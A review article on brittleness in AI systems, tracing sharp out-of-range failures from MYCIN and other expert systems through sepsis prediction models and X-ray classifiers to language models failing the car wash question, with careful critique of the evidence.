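# Brittleness in AI, from Expert Systems to Language Models

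## What brittleness means and which AI systems have shown it

Brittleness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency of a system to perform well on a familiar range of cases but fail sharply, often without warning, just outside it. Researchers first complained of brittleness in expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied if-then rules, obtained from human specialists, to a narrow field. They have since reported it in speech recognisers, image classifiers and chatbots, which work on quite different principles. It takes some care to tell whether these systems share the same fault or whether the word now covers several different ones.

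John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, gave the definition of brittleness that others adopted. In *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that expert systems were "brittle" because they lacked common sense. He meant that they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

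These two faults can occur separately. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses the example of MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers began in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete, so somebody would have had to add the bacterium by hand. Until then, the program responded to any new bacterium with the message "unrecognized response". This is a failure to extend, but the physician can see it. When the user reported cholera, MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic and displayed no such message.

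Bruce Buchanan, who helped build MYCIN, had pointed out the second fault before McCarthy. In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), he listed it among the field's limits, writing that expert systems offered little guidance about whether a new problem suited them or where their expertise ended.

Later definitions emphasise the system's performance more than the designers' labour. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define brittleness as the failure to produce reasonable results, or any results, on challenges just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise. They hold that it applies equally to the expert systems of the 1980s and to systems that learn from large amounts of data. Their evidence that it applies equally is published blunders rather than measured rates, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*,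 describes the expert systems' results at or outside the boundary of their knowledge as unreliable at best. The definition at the head of this section follows the later usage and keeps McCarthy's point about missing warnings.

### Sharp falls, gentle falls and low scores

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence until they reach the edge of their knowledge, where their performance drops sharply. This edge is called the knowledge cliff, and it is what most people picture when they call a system brittle. The alternative is graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually as cases become less familiar.

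On this account, people also reach the edge of their competence, but their plateau is broader and their fall gentler because they have weaker, more general knowledge beneath their specialised knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on handbook data for the components, then on switching the circuit off and on, and finally on hitting it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for this part of their argument than for the claim that specialised knowledge produces expert performance, and they described the plateau and the drop without measuring either. The idea stuck anyway. Karp and Wilkins (1989) record in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* that, by the end of the decade, critics included graceful degradation among the abilities they said the first expert systems could not have.

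Brittleness in this sense depends on how much a system's performance varies across settings, not on how good it is overall. A program that gets 60% of cases right in every setting is poor but not brittle. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures a related property, narrowness, by how many human interventions a system needs when its context changes. By this measure, a very capable system can be narrower than a modestly capable one. The measure is close to the first half of McCarthy's definition, the difficulty of extending a system. It does not capture the second half, since a system might need many interventions and give warning each time.

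"Unfamiliar" also needs a testable definition. The usual term is distribution shift, which means that the cases a system handles in use differ from the cases used to build it. Cases like those used to build it are called in-distribution, and others are called out-of-distribution. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a program that learns to predict pneumonia from one hospital's records and may not transfer to a nearby hospital. The disease is the same, but the patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ.

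A shift can also be in how the user gives instructions, even when the subject matter stays the same. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports an experiment by Laban and colleagues, who simulated more than 200,000 conversations with that year's leading chatbots. Performance fell by 39% on average when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several turns instead of in one message. The models made assumptions too early and then failed to recover from them.

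### Where each kind of system gets its competence

What counts as familiar depends on where a system's competence comes from. Four paradigms, or dominant ways of building AI systems, matter here.

Expert systems flourished from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Each had a knowledge base of rules and an inference engine that applied them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses letters to explain how rules chain together. If one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C, the engine can get from A to C. MYCIN mostly worked backward. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, and prompted the physician for facts that the rules could not supply.

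One of these rules, number 36, appears in full in van Melle, *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. The strength is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses degree of belief and is not a probability. Suppose the physician is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and a little surer that the organism is anaerobic (0.9). The arithmetic, which Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, sets out, takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own strength:

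min(1.0, 0.8, 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

MYCIN now assigns "bacteroides" a certainty of 0.48. Any certainty above 0.2 satisfies another rule's condition, so rule 60 can fire. If the organism is a bacteroides, this rule recommends choosing among five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top. MYCIN had about 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful, narrow tasks. A few hundred rules can therefore cover a small field well. Performance drops sharply outside that field because the system has none of the general knowledge that the engineer with the faulty circuit could draw on.

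Writing rules was slow work, and in the late 1980s and the 1990s researchers turned to programs that estimated their own rules from data, as speech researchers had begun doing in the 1970s. Given thousands of sentences whose grammar linguists have marked by hand, a statistical parser can count how often a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to the verb before it and how often to the noun. If it belongs to the verb "eat" in 70 cases out of 100, the parser puts the probability at 0.7 the next time. A speech recogniser similarly uses transcribed recordings to estimate which sounds go with which words and which words follow one another. When a word is missing from the counts, the program can use a cruder count that ignores the particular word. These systems therefore had a modest version of the fallback that Lenat and Feigenbaum found missing in expert systems. But the cruder counts come from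 the same material as the detailed ones, so if that material is all of one kind, the fallback is limited to that kind too.

Deep networks also learn from labelled examples, but people no longer have to choose the features. Earlier methods needed somebody to turn a medical scan into a list of features such as "inflammation". A deep network takes in the raw image and passes it through many layers of simple numerical units, joined by adjustable connections called weights. In training, the network produces a label, and an algorithm compares it with the correct one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over millions of repetitions, the early layers come to respond to lines and colours and the later ones to parts of objects. Senator dates the breakthrough in computer vision to 2012. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training data, including accidental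 ones. If most photographs of cows show grass, then grass helps to predict "cow". A pattern that gives right answers in the training data but does not hold in general is called a shortcut.

Language models are also deep networks, mostly transformers, a design from 2017 that relates each word in a passage to the others. They first learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which requires no labels because the text itself contains the answers. GPT-3 (2020) was trained this way. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions followed well and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to improve performance in specific domains, and argues that no such further training can make a model easier to explain. If the gains stay within the domains that developers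 chose to reward, further training may give a model a new familiar range inside the old one, with its own edge where performance drops.

The limits of what a system can handle have also become harder to find. MYCIN stored the bacteria it could deal with in a list named ORGANISMS, which anyone could print. A statistical parser's tallies can at least be inspected. In a deep network, as Dhar puts it, the learned relationships are smeared across the weights, and in a language model they come from more text than anyone could have read. Nobody can print a list of what such a system covers, so people have to test it, and the results depend heavily on what the test includes.

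### A worked example

Suppose system A gets 95% of familiar cases right and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while system B gets 85% and 80%. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, from 0 to 1, then overall accuracy, in per cent, is 95 − 45*u* for A and 85 − 5*u* for B.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| 25% | 83.75 | 83.75 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 82.5 |

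A test made up entirely of familiar cases puts A ten points ahead and gives no hint that the order could ever reverse. Most tests are of roughly this kind, because the easiest way to make one is to set aside some of the material that the builders have already collected. (Researchers on image classifiers have a measure for what such a test misses: effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.)

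In this example, the better system depends on the share of unfamiliar cases. When that share is below 25%, A makes fewer mistakes even though it is brittle, so someone who knew that unfamiliar cases were rare would be right to choose it. But people seldom know the share in advance, and it can change after they choose.

Out of 100 cases, half of them unfamiliar, A makes 27.5 mistakes on average, with 2.5 on the familiar half and 25 on the other. If A could detect the unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person instead of answering, which is called abstention, it would make only 2.5 mistakes on average and hand over 50 cases. That is a lot of work for the person, but it is much better than 25 wrong answers that look just like the right ones.

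### What to ask of the evidence

For any report of brittleness, it matters how sharply performance falls, whether the system detects this, and whether a later paradigm removed the same failure, left it, or moved it to harder cases.

Two scores are not enough to show that a system's performance drops steeply. A fall from 95% to 50% might mean only that the second set of cases is harder for everyone, including specialists, so the comparison needs a control, either people or a system whose builders had cases of the second kind. System A might also lose its 45 points all at once or gradually as cases become less familiar, and only a test with several grades of unfamiliarity could show which.

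A system counts as noticing a fall in its performance if it gives a usable signal, such as low confidence, a refusal or a request for help. A number attached to the answer is not enough. MYCIN's 0.48 for bacteroides expresses how well the evidence supports that answer under its rules, not whether the patient's problem belongs in MYCIN's field. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models still lack the self-monitoring that people use to catch a run of errors and recover, even where the models are stronger at each separate step. It illustrates this with a single chess endgame, which it concedes a later release might handle. It also argues that people badly misjudge how an AI system's behaviour will carry over from one task to another. If so, users cannot be relied on to recognise a fall when the system gives no warning.

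Determining whether a later paradigm has fixed an old failure requires running the same test on the old and new systems, then a harder version on the new one. Few researchers have done both. Success on a famous example is not enough, because the example may by then be in the new system's training data, or the same weakness may reappear in a slightly harder case. A failure by the new system also doesn't show that nothing has changed if the task was far beyond the old system's abilities.

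No single kind of evidence answers all three questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of single failures | That a failure can happen, and sometimes why | How often it happens |
| Evaluations and surveys of systems in use | How systems fare with real users and real cases | Whether brittleness, cost or poor upkeep explains a bad result |
| Transfer experiments, which train on one source and measure on another | The size of the fall | Whether the second source is simply harder |
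| Familiar tasks altered on purpose | Which change brings on the fall | Whether such changes occur in ordinary use |
| Tests of abstention | Whether warnings rise as accuracy falls | Whether they also rise for cases the testers never thought of |
| Trials of proposed cures | Whether more knowledge or more data shrinks the fall | Whether the gain reaches beyond the cases in the trial |
| Retests, which give an old test to a newer system | Whether a known failure has gone | Whether it has moved to harder cases |
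| Studies of human experts | Whether sharp falls are peculiar to machines | How far the human and machine tasks match |
| Theorems | What no learner can guarantee from finite experience, under stated assumptions | How closely real tasks fit the assumptions |
| Past predictions | How well earlier forecasts of a cure turned out | Whether the next method resembles the earlier ones |

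## Reports of single failures, from MYCIN to language models

Reports of single failures are the oldest evidence of brittleness and the easiest to collect. An accurate report can reveal why a system failed but not how often it fails, because people pass on the absurd answers and forget the ordinary ones.

### The cholera patient and the pregnant man

In McCarthy's cholera example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die from the fluid loss long before the two weeks were up.

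The failure came from the limits on what MYCIN's rules could refer to. McCarthy lists bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so the builders had no terms for writing a rule about a patient dying before the treatment worked. MYCIN's message for unknown bacteria didn't help either, because the program apparently had the name of this one.

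McCarthy did not think the example was damning, because a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the discussion in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, a questioner argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense" and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any. Some specialists would have let doctors buy the program if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it fit only for experiments because it did not recognise its limits.

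McCarthy's defence works for an error this gross, because any doctor would catch it. It is weaker for slightly wrong recommendations, which do not make good stories. The example also does not show how MYCIN did with the infections it was built for, where it scored about as well as specialists.

The "pregnant male syndrome" is a simpler case. An expert system concludes from a male patient's laboratory results that he is pregnant, because it has no rule that only women become pregnant. Compton, Preston and colleagues call this the classic example in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, but add "apocryphal?" in brackets. The story has no named system, place or date, so it is very weak evidence that the error ever occurred. The mechanism is plausible, though, since a rule that checks only laboratory values will fire for a man whose values match. Adding a condition that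 the patient is female would prevent the error.

Compton and colleagues think common sense would not prevent every failure. They report that even fairly complete systems make stupid errors inside their own field, because data can combine in so many ways that experts are never asked about most of the combinations.

### The neural network and the tanks

The best-known story of this kind about a neural network involves the US Army, which in a common version wanted a network that could find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, trained the network on 100 and found that it classified the other 100 perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize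 the weather instead of tanks.

The tank story probably never happened, though it would be a good example of a shortcut. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks stood in sun or under cloud. In one, the problem was how a laboratory had developed the film. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992 but called it a legend only once.

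In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk at about that time on a network that detected tanks, where he suggested from the audience that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern proposes that Fredkin had heard about Kanal's project, and that people later retold his suggestion as fact. The link between the project and the talk is a reasonable guess.

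A newer story is already changing in the same way. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice the flaw. A year later, another writer presented the flaw as an accident.

Gwern accepts that shortcuts are real but doubts that they often ruin systems in practice. This claim is about frequency, so neither the tank story nor its debunking can settle it. Gwern also cites transfer experiments, which are the right sort of evidence.

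### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Anyone could repeat the test, and other people did so within days.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) reports a test for the company Opper that put the car wash question to each model once. Eleven models answered correctly. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 varied. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single trial and then failed all ten. The reason given in its one correct answer was that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than a short drive.

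One trial is weak evidence of how reliably a model answers a question. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, it gets *n* answers right in a row with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.7, it passes a single trial 70% of the time but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Even ten correct answers don't establish that a model is always right, since a model with *p* = 0.9 answers all ten correctly about 35% of the time.

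Wunderlich also included a human control, which the original post lacked. Given the same two options and answering quickly, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive, and the rest made the same mistake as the chatbots.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance set at 100 metres, and varied the instructions that came before the question. One version gave the model the role of an expert adviser. Another added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway. A third made the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, a scheme from job-interview coaching known as STAR. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and within the more than 60 lines of instructions that ran Jo's own interview-coaching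 product.

| Instructions before the question | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
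| STAR inside the product's instructions, first profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| STAR inside the product's instructions, second profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

The difference between 6 and 17 correct answers is too large to attribute to chance. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 are only one or two answers each, and Jo reads too much into them by crediting each layer of instructions with a separate gain.

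The written answers suggest how STAR worked. The task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The product's longer instructions included "Lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made the model give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one manual test the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps and ended by advising the user to drive. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long instructions differed from the short ones in many ways, and Jo tested no lengths in between. Jo also did not give Sonnet 4.6 the question alone, so STAR's contribution to its perfect score is unknown.

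Jo's first study also began with an anecdote, in which the coaching product answered "drive" when other chatbots said "walk". In the follow-up, Jo withdraws the anecdote as evidence. Jo could not reproduce the answer and now thinks it had little to do with STAR.

### How distance outweighs the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models lean towards walking as the distance changes. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

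*s*(*d*) = ln [ P(walk) / P(drive) ]

at distance *d*, so a positive score favours walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, the score should fall with distance. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, because no distance makes it sensible to leave the car behind. In fact the two curves had nearly the same shape:

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The models weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need should have decided the answer by itself. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was just +0.9, so a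 shift of about −2.5 took it to −1.6, or odds of roughly five to one for driving. In all these models, the score changes gradually, but the answer flips abruptly when the score crosses zero.

A correct answer can therefore come from a general tendency to recommend driving. To check for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, each pair differing by a small edit that removes the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. When nothing required the more laborious option, the ten models tested still chose it in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a real requirement, but it acted on a nonexistent one in 18% of trials.

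Jo's question alone is a poor test of a proposed fix, because its right answer is always "drive" and a prompt that made a model say "drive" to everything would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model brought a reliable gain, and it was small. That prompt told the model to break the goal into steps, which is close to what STAR does.

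In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues named this weakness salience bias in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Prominent details, such as numbers, lead a model to calculate while overlooking something the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added figures that invite planning. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These results do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had failed and reworded those it had handled too easily. They say the collection is meant to expose weaknesses.

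Wu and colleagues then took cases where four of the models had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked each model about the physical fact on its own. Each got more than 90% of these right. This is good evidence that the knowledge was available in those cases, though it is less surprising given that the models had already mentioned the problem once. The result doesn't show what happened in answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

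### Missing knowledge and outweighed knowledge

The expert systems failed because they lacked the relevant knowledge. In the pregnant-man story, somebody could print the rules, find the gap and add a rule that would apply to every later patient. The cholera case needed more work because MYCIN had no terms for illness or death, but the fix was still to add what was missing.

Adding facts did much less for the car wash question. Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials after Jo supplied the car's location. Yet when the model got the bare question wrong and Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, it corrected itself 95% of the time, though Jo concedes that this follow-up is a heavy hint. The model lacked a reliable way to apply the relevant fact before it answered. A prompt can provide one, but the score for the same four steps fell from 100% to between 0 and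 30% when other instructions surrounded them. A rule in an expert system is less affected by what surrounds it, but somebody has to write each rule, whereas the move from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 raised STAR's score from 85% to 100% without any change to the prompt.

Newer models mostly pass the original question. In single trials that Opper published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all chose to drive, and by July Opper had the same answer from Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. That May, Christopher Horrocks tried a similar question in the consumer apps, once per setting. *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports that GPT-5.5 still recommended walking with its "thinking" option off, but recommended driving with it on.

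The question had also become famous by then, with more than 900 comments on one discussion site alone, so later models may have been trained on it. Claude Fable 5's reply called it "a classic trick question". A less famous question of the same type makes a better test. Li and colleagues asked the July 2026 versions of ten slightly older models about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose to drive 46% of the time.

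## Evaluations and surveys of systems in use

Evaluations count a system's successes as well as its failures. In medicine, researchers have evaluated systems from every paradigm, mostly on real patients' records and sometimes while doctors were using the system. There is less evidence on business systems, but it covers ten years or more for some of them.

### Expert systems for doctors

The best-known test of MYCIN used ten difficult meningitis cases that a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods had picked from a county hospital's records. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions,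 without knowing that one of the ten prescribers was a program.

The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% and the student got 30%. MYCIN clearly performed at the specialists' level, but the evidence that it beat them is weak, since it had 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist had 50. No prescriber scored above 65%, partly because the raters disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the raters would have done. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

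All ten patients had an illness that MYCIN's rules covered, so the test didn't show how the system performed near the limits of its knowledge. One case gave slight evidence that MYCIN could tolerate missing information. The patient had purpura, a purplish rash that pointed to the right diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues report that MYCIN would have treated the same infection without it, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid.

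*Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) names six landmark programs and notes that four, evidently including MYCIN, only reached the prototype stage, so evidence from later use has to come from commercial programs. In 1994, four commercial programs were tested on 105 difficult cases, which ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, but only 19% to 37% of the suggested diagnoses were relevant. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered. A doctor could benefit from such a list if they could already tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

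One of the four programs was Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ranked diseases by how strongly the patient's findings pointed to them. Researchers at a teaching hospital in Calgary tested it on a less selective set of patients. They went through 1,144 consecutive admissions from 1991 to 1993 and kept the 154 patients who had come in with an undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was certain. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it entered what doctors had known at the time of referral. QMR ranked the right diagnosis among its first five in 40% of cases when one physician entered the information and 36% when the other did.

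The researchers also checked whether each patient's disease was in QMR's knowledge base, which shows how much of the failure came from a knowledge cliff. The disease was missing for 17 of the 154 patients, so QMR could not have diagnosed them correctly. These patients account for a little under a fifth of each physician's failures (92 for the first and 98 for the second). Without them, the success rates rise only to 45% and 41%.

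In the other failures, QMR's knowledge base included the disease, but the program ranked it too low or left it off the list. For a woman with fever, nausea and abdominal pain, it listed more than 200 possibilities and ranked the correct one, an abscess, 156th. For a man with several complications of diabetes, it listed 85 possibilities but missed a bloodstream infection that the researchers thought a clinician would have suspected immediately. Adding the missing rare diseases to QMR would not have helped these two patients.

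QMR did much better with more information. When another user entered the complete findings from 27 published cases, the right diagnosis was among QMR's first five 93% of the time. Patients at the start of an investigation are harder for doctors to diagnose too, and the Calgary researchers did not test any doctors on the same limited information. Without that comparison, the disappointing 40% in their study isn't evidence of a sharp fall in performance.

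### A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Statistical models have reached far more patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used logistic regression rather than a deep network. Logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability.

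Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it)

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Other hospitals got different results. *Patient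 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which combines many small decision trees and can be adjusted by each hospital using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four sites had adjusted the new version to their own patients beforehand, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from the local data.

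Even after this adjustment, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

It is tempting to put the whole spread in AUC down to brittleness, but the patients differed as well. The two lowest figures came from specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex and more of them developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. Case mix can also change a result when the model performs exactly as before. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, *c* the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone, and *p* the share of patients who have sepsis. The share of flagged patients who really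 have it is then

*sp* / [ *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) ]

At Oregon Health & Science University, *s* was 0.60, *c* was 0.88 and *p* was 0.064, which gives 0.25, or one correct alarm in four. At MetroHealth in Cleveland *p* was only 0.018. If the model had kept its Oregon values of *s* and *c* there, the share of correct alarms would have dropped to 0.08. Two-thirds of the alarm's apparent precision would have disappeared with no change in how well it told patients apart. (In fact the model did better in Cleveland, where *c* was 0.96, and one alarm in five was correct.)

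Doctors' behaviour complicates the results further. The first version treated antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected infection. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders could help make its own prediction come true. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

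These figures leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores during the first hour if there is no blood count yet. That is a useful warning about the model's limits, but it applied to 30% of the encounters with sepsis at Michigan, and the evaluation excluded them.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

With the sepsis alarm, nobody could vary the hospital and hold everything else fixed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) came closer in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, because they used stored X-rays and could choose which ones to train on. Their study simulated screening rather than testing it in a working clinic. They trained a deep network on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815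 on images from Indiana.

Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 comes from an inflated starting figure rather than brittleness. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and at the NIH only 1.2%, so ranking the images by hospital without looking at them would give an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell the hospitals apart, and it did so almost perfectly, partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either, so it recognised pneumonia about as well there as at the hospitals where it was trained.

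A second experiment indicates, though, that relying on the hospital can do harm. Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every set but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
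|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more of the cases. The network was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. An ordinary test on held-out images would have favoured the first network in the table, which did worst of the five in Indiana.

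The network trained only at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana, but Indiana had so few cases that a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how their images were labeled. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to move, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the apparent change in accuracy between hospitals may reflect a difference in what the labels mean.

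### Members of the public with a chatbot

Doctors and nurses read the output of a sepsis alarm, but anyone can ask a language model for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave them written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to imagine as their own. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

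When researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models' responses included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the figure was about 69%. Participants who had used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own answers, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

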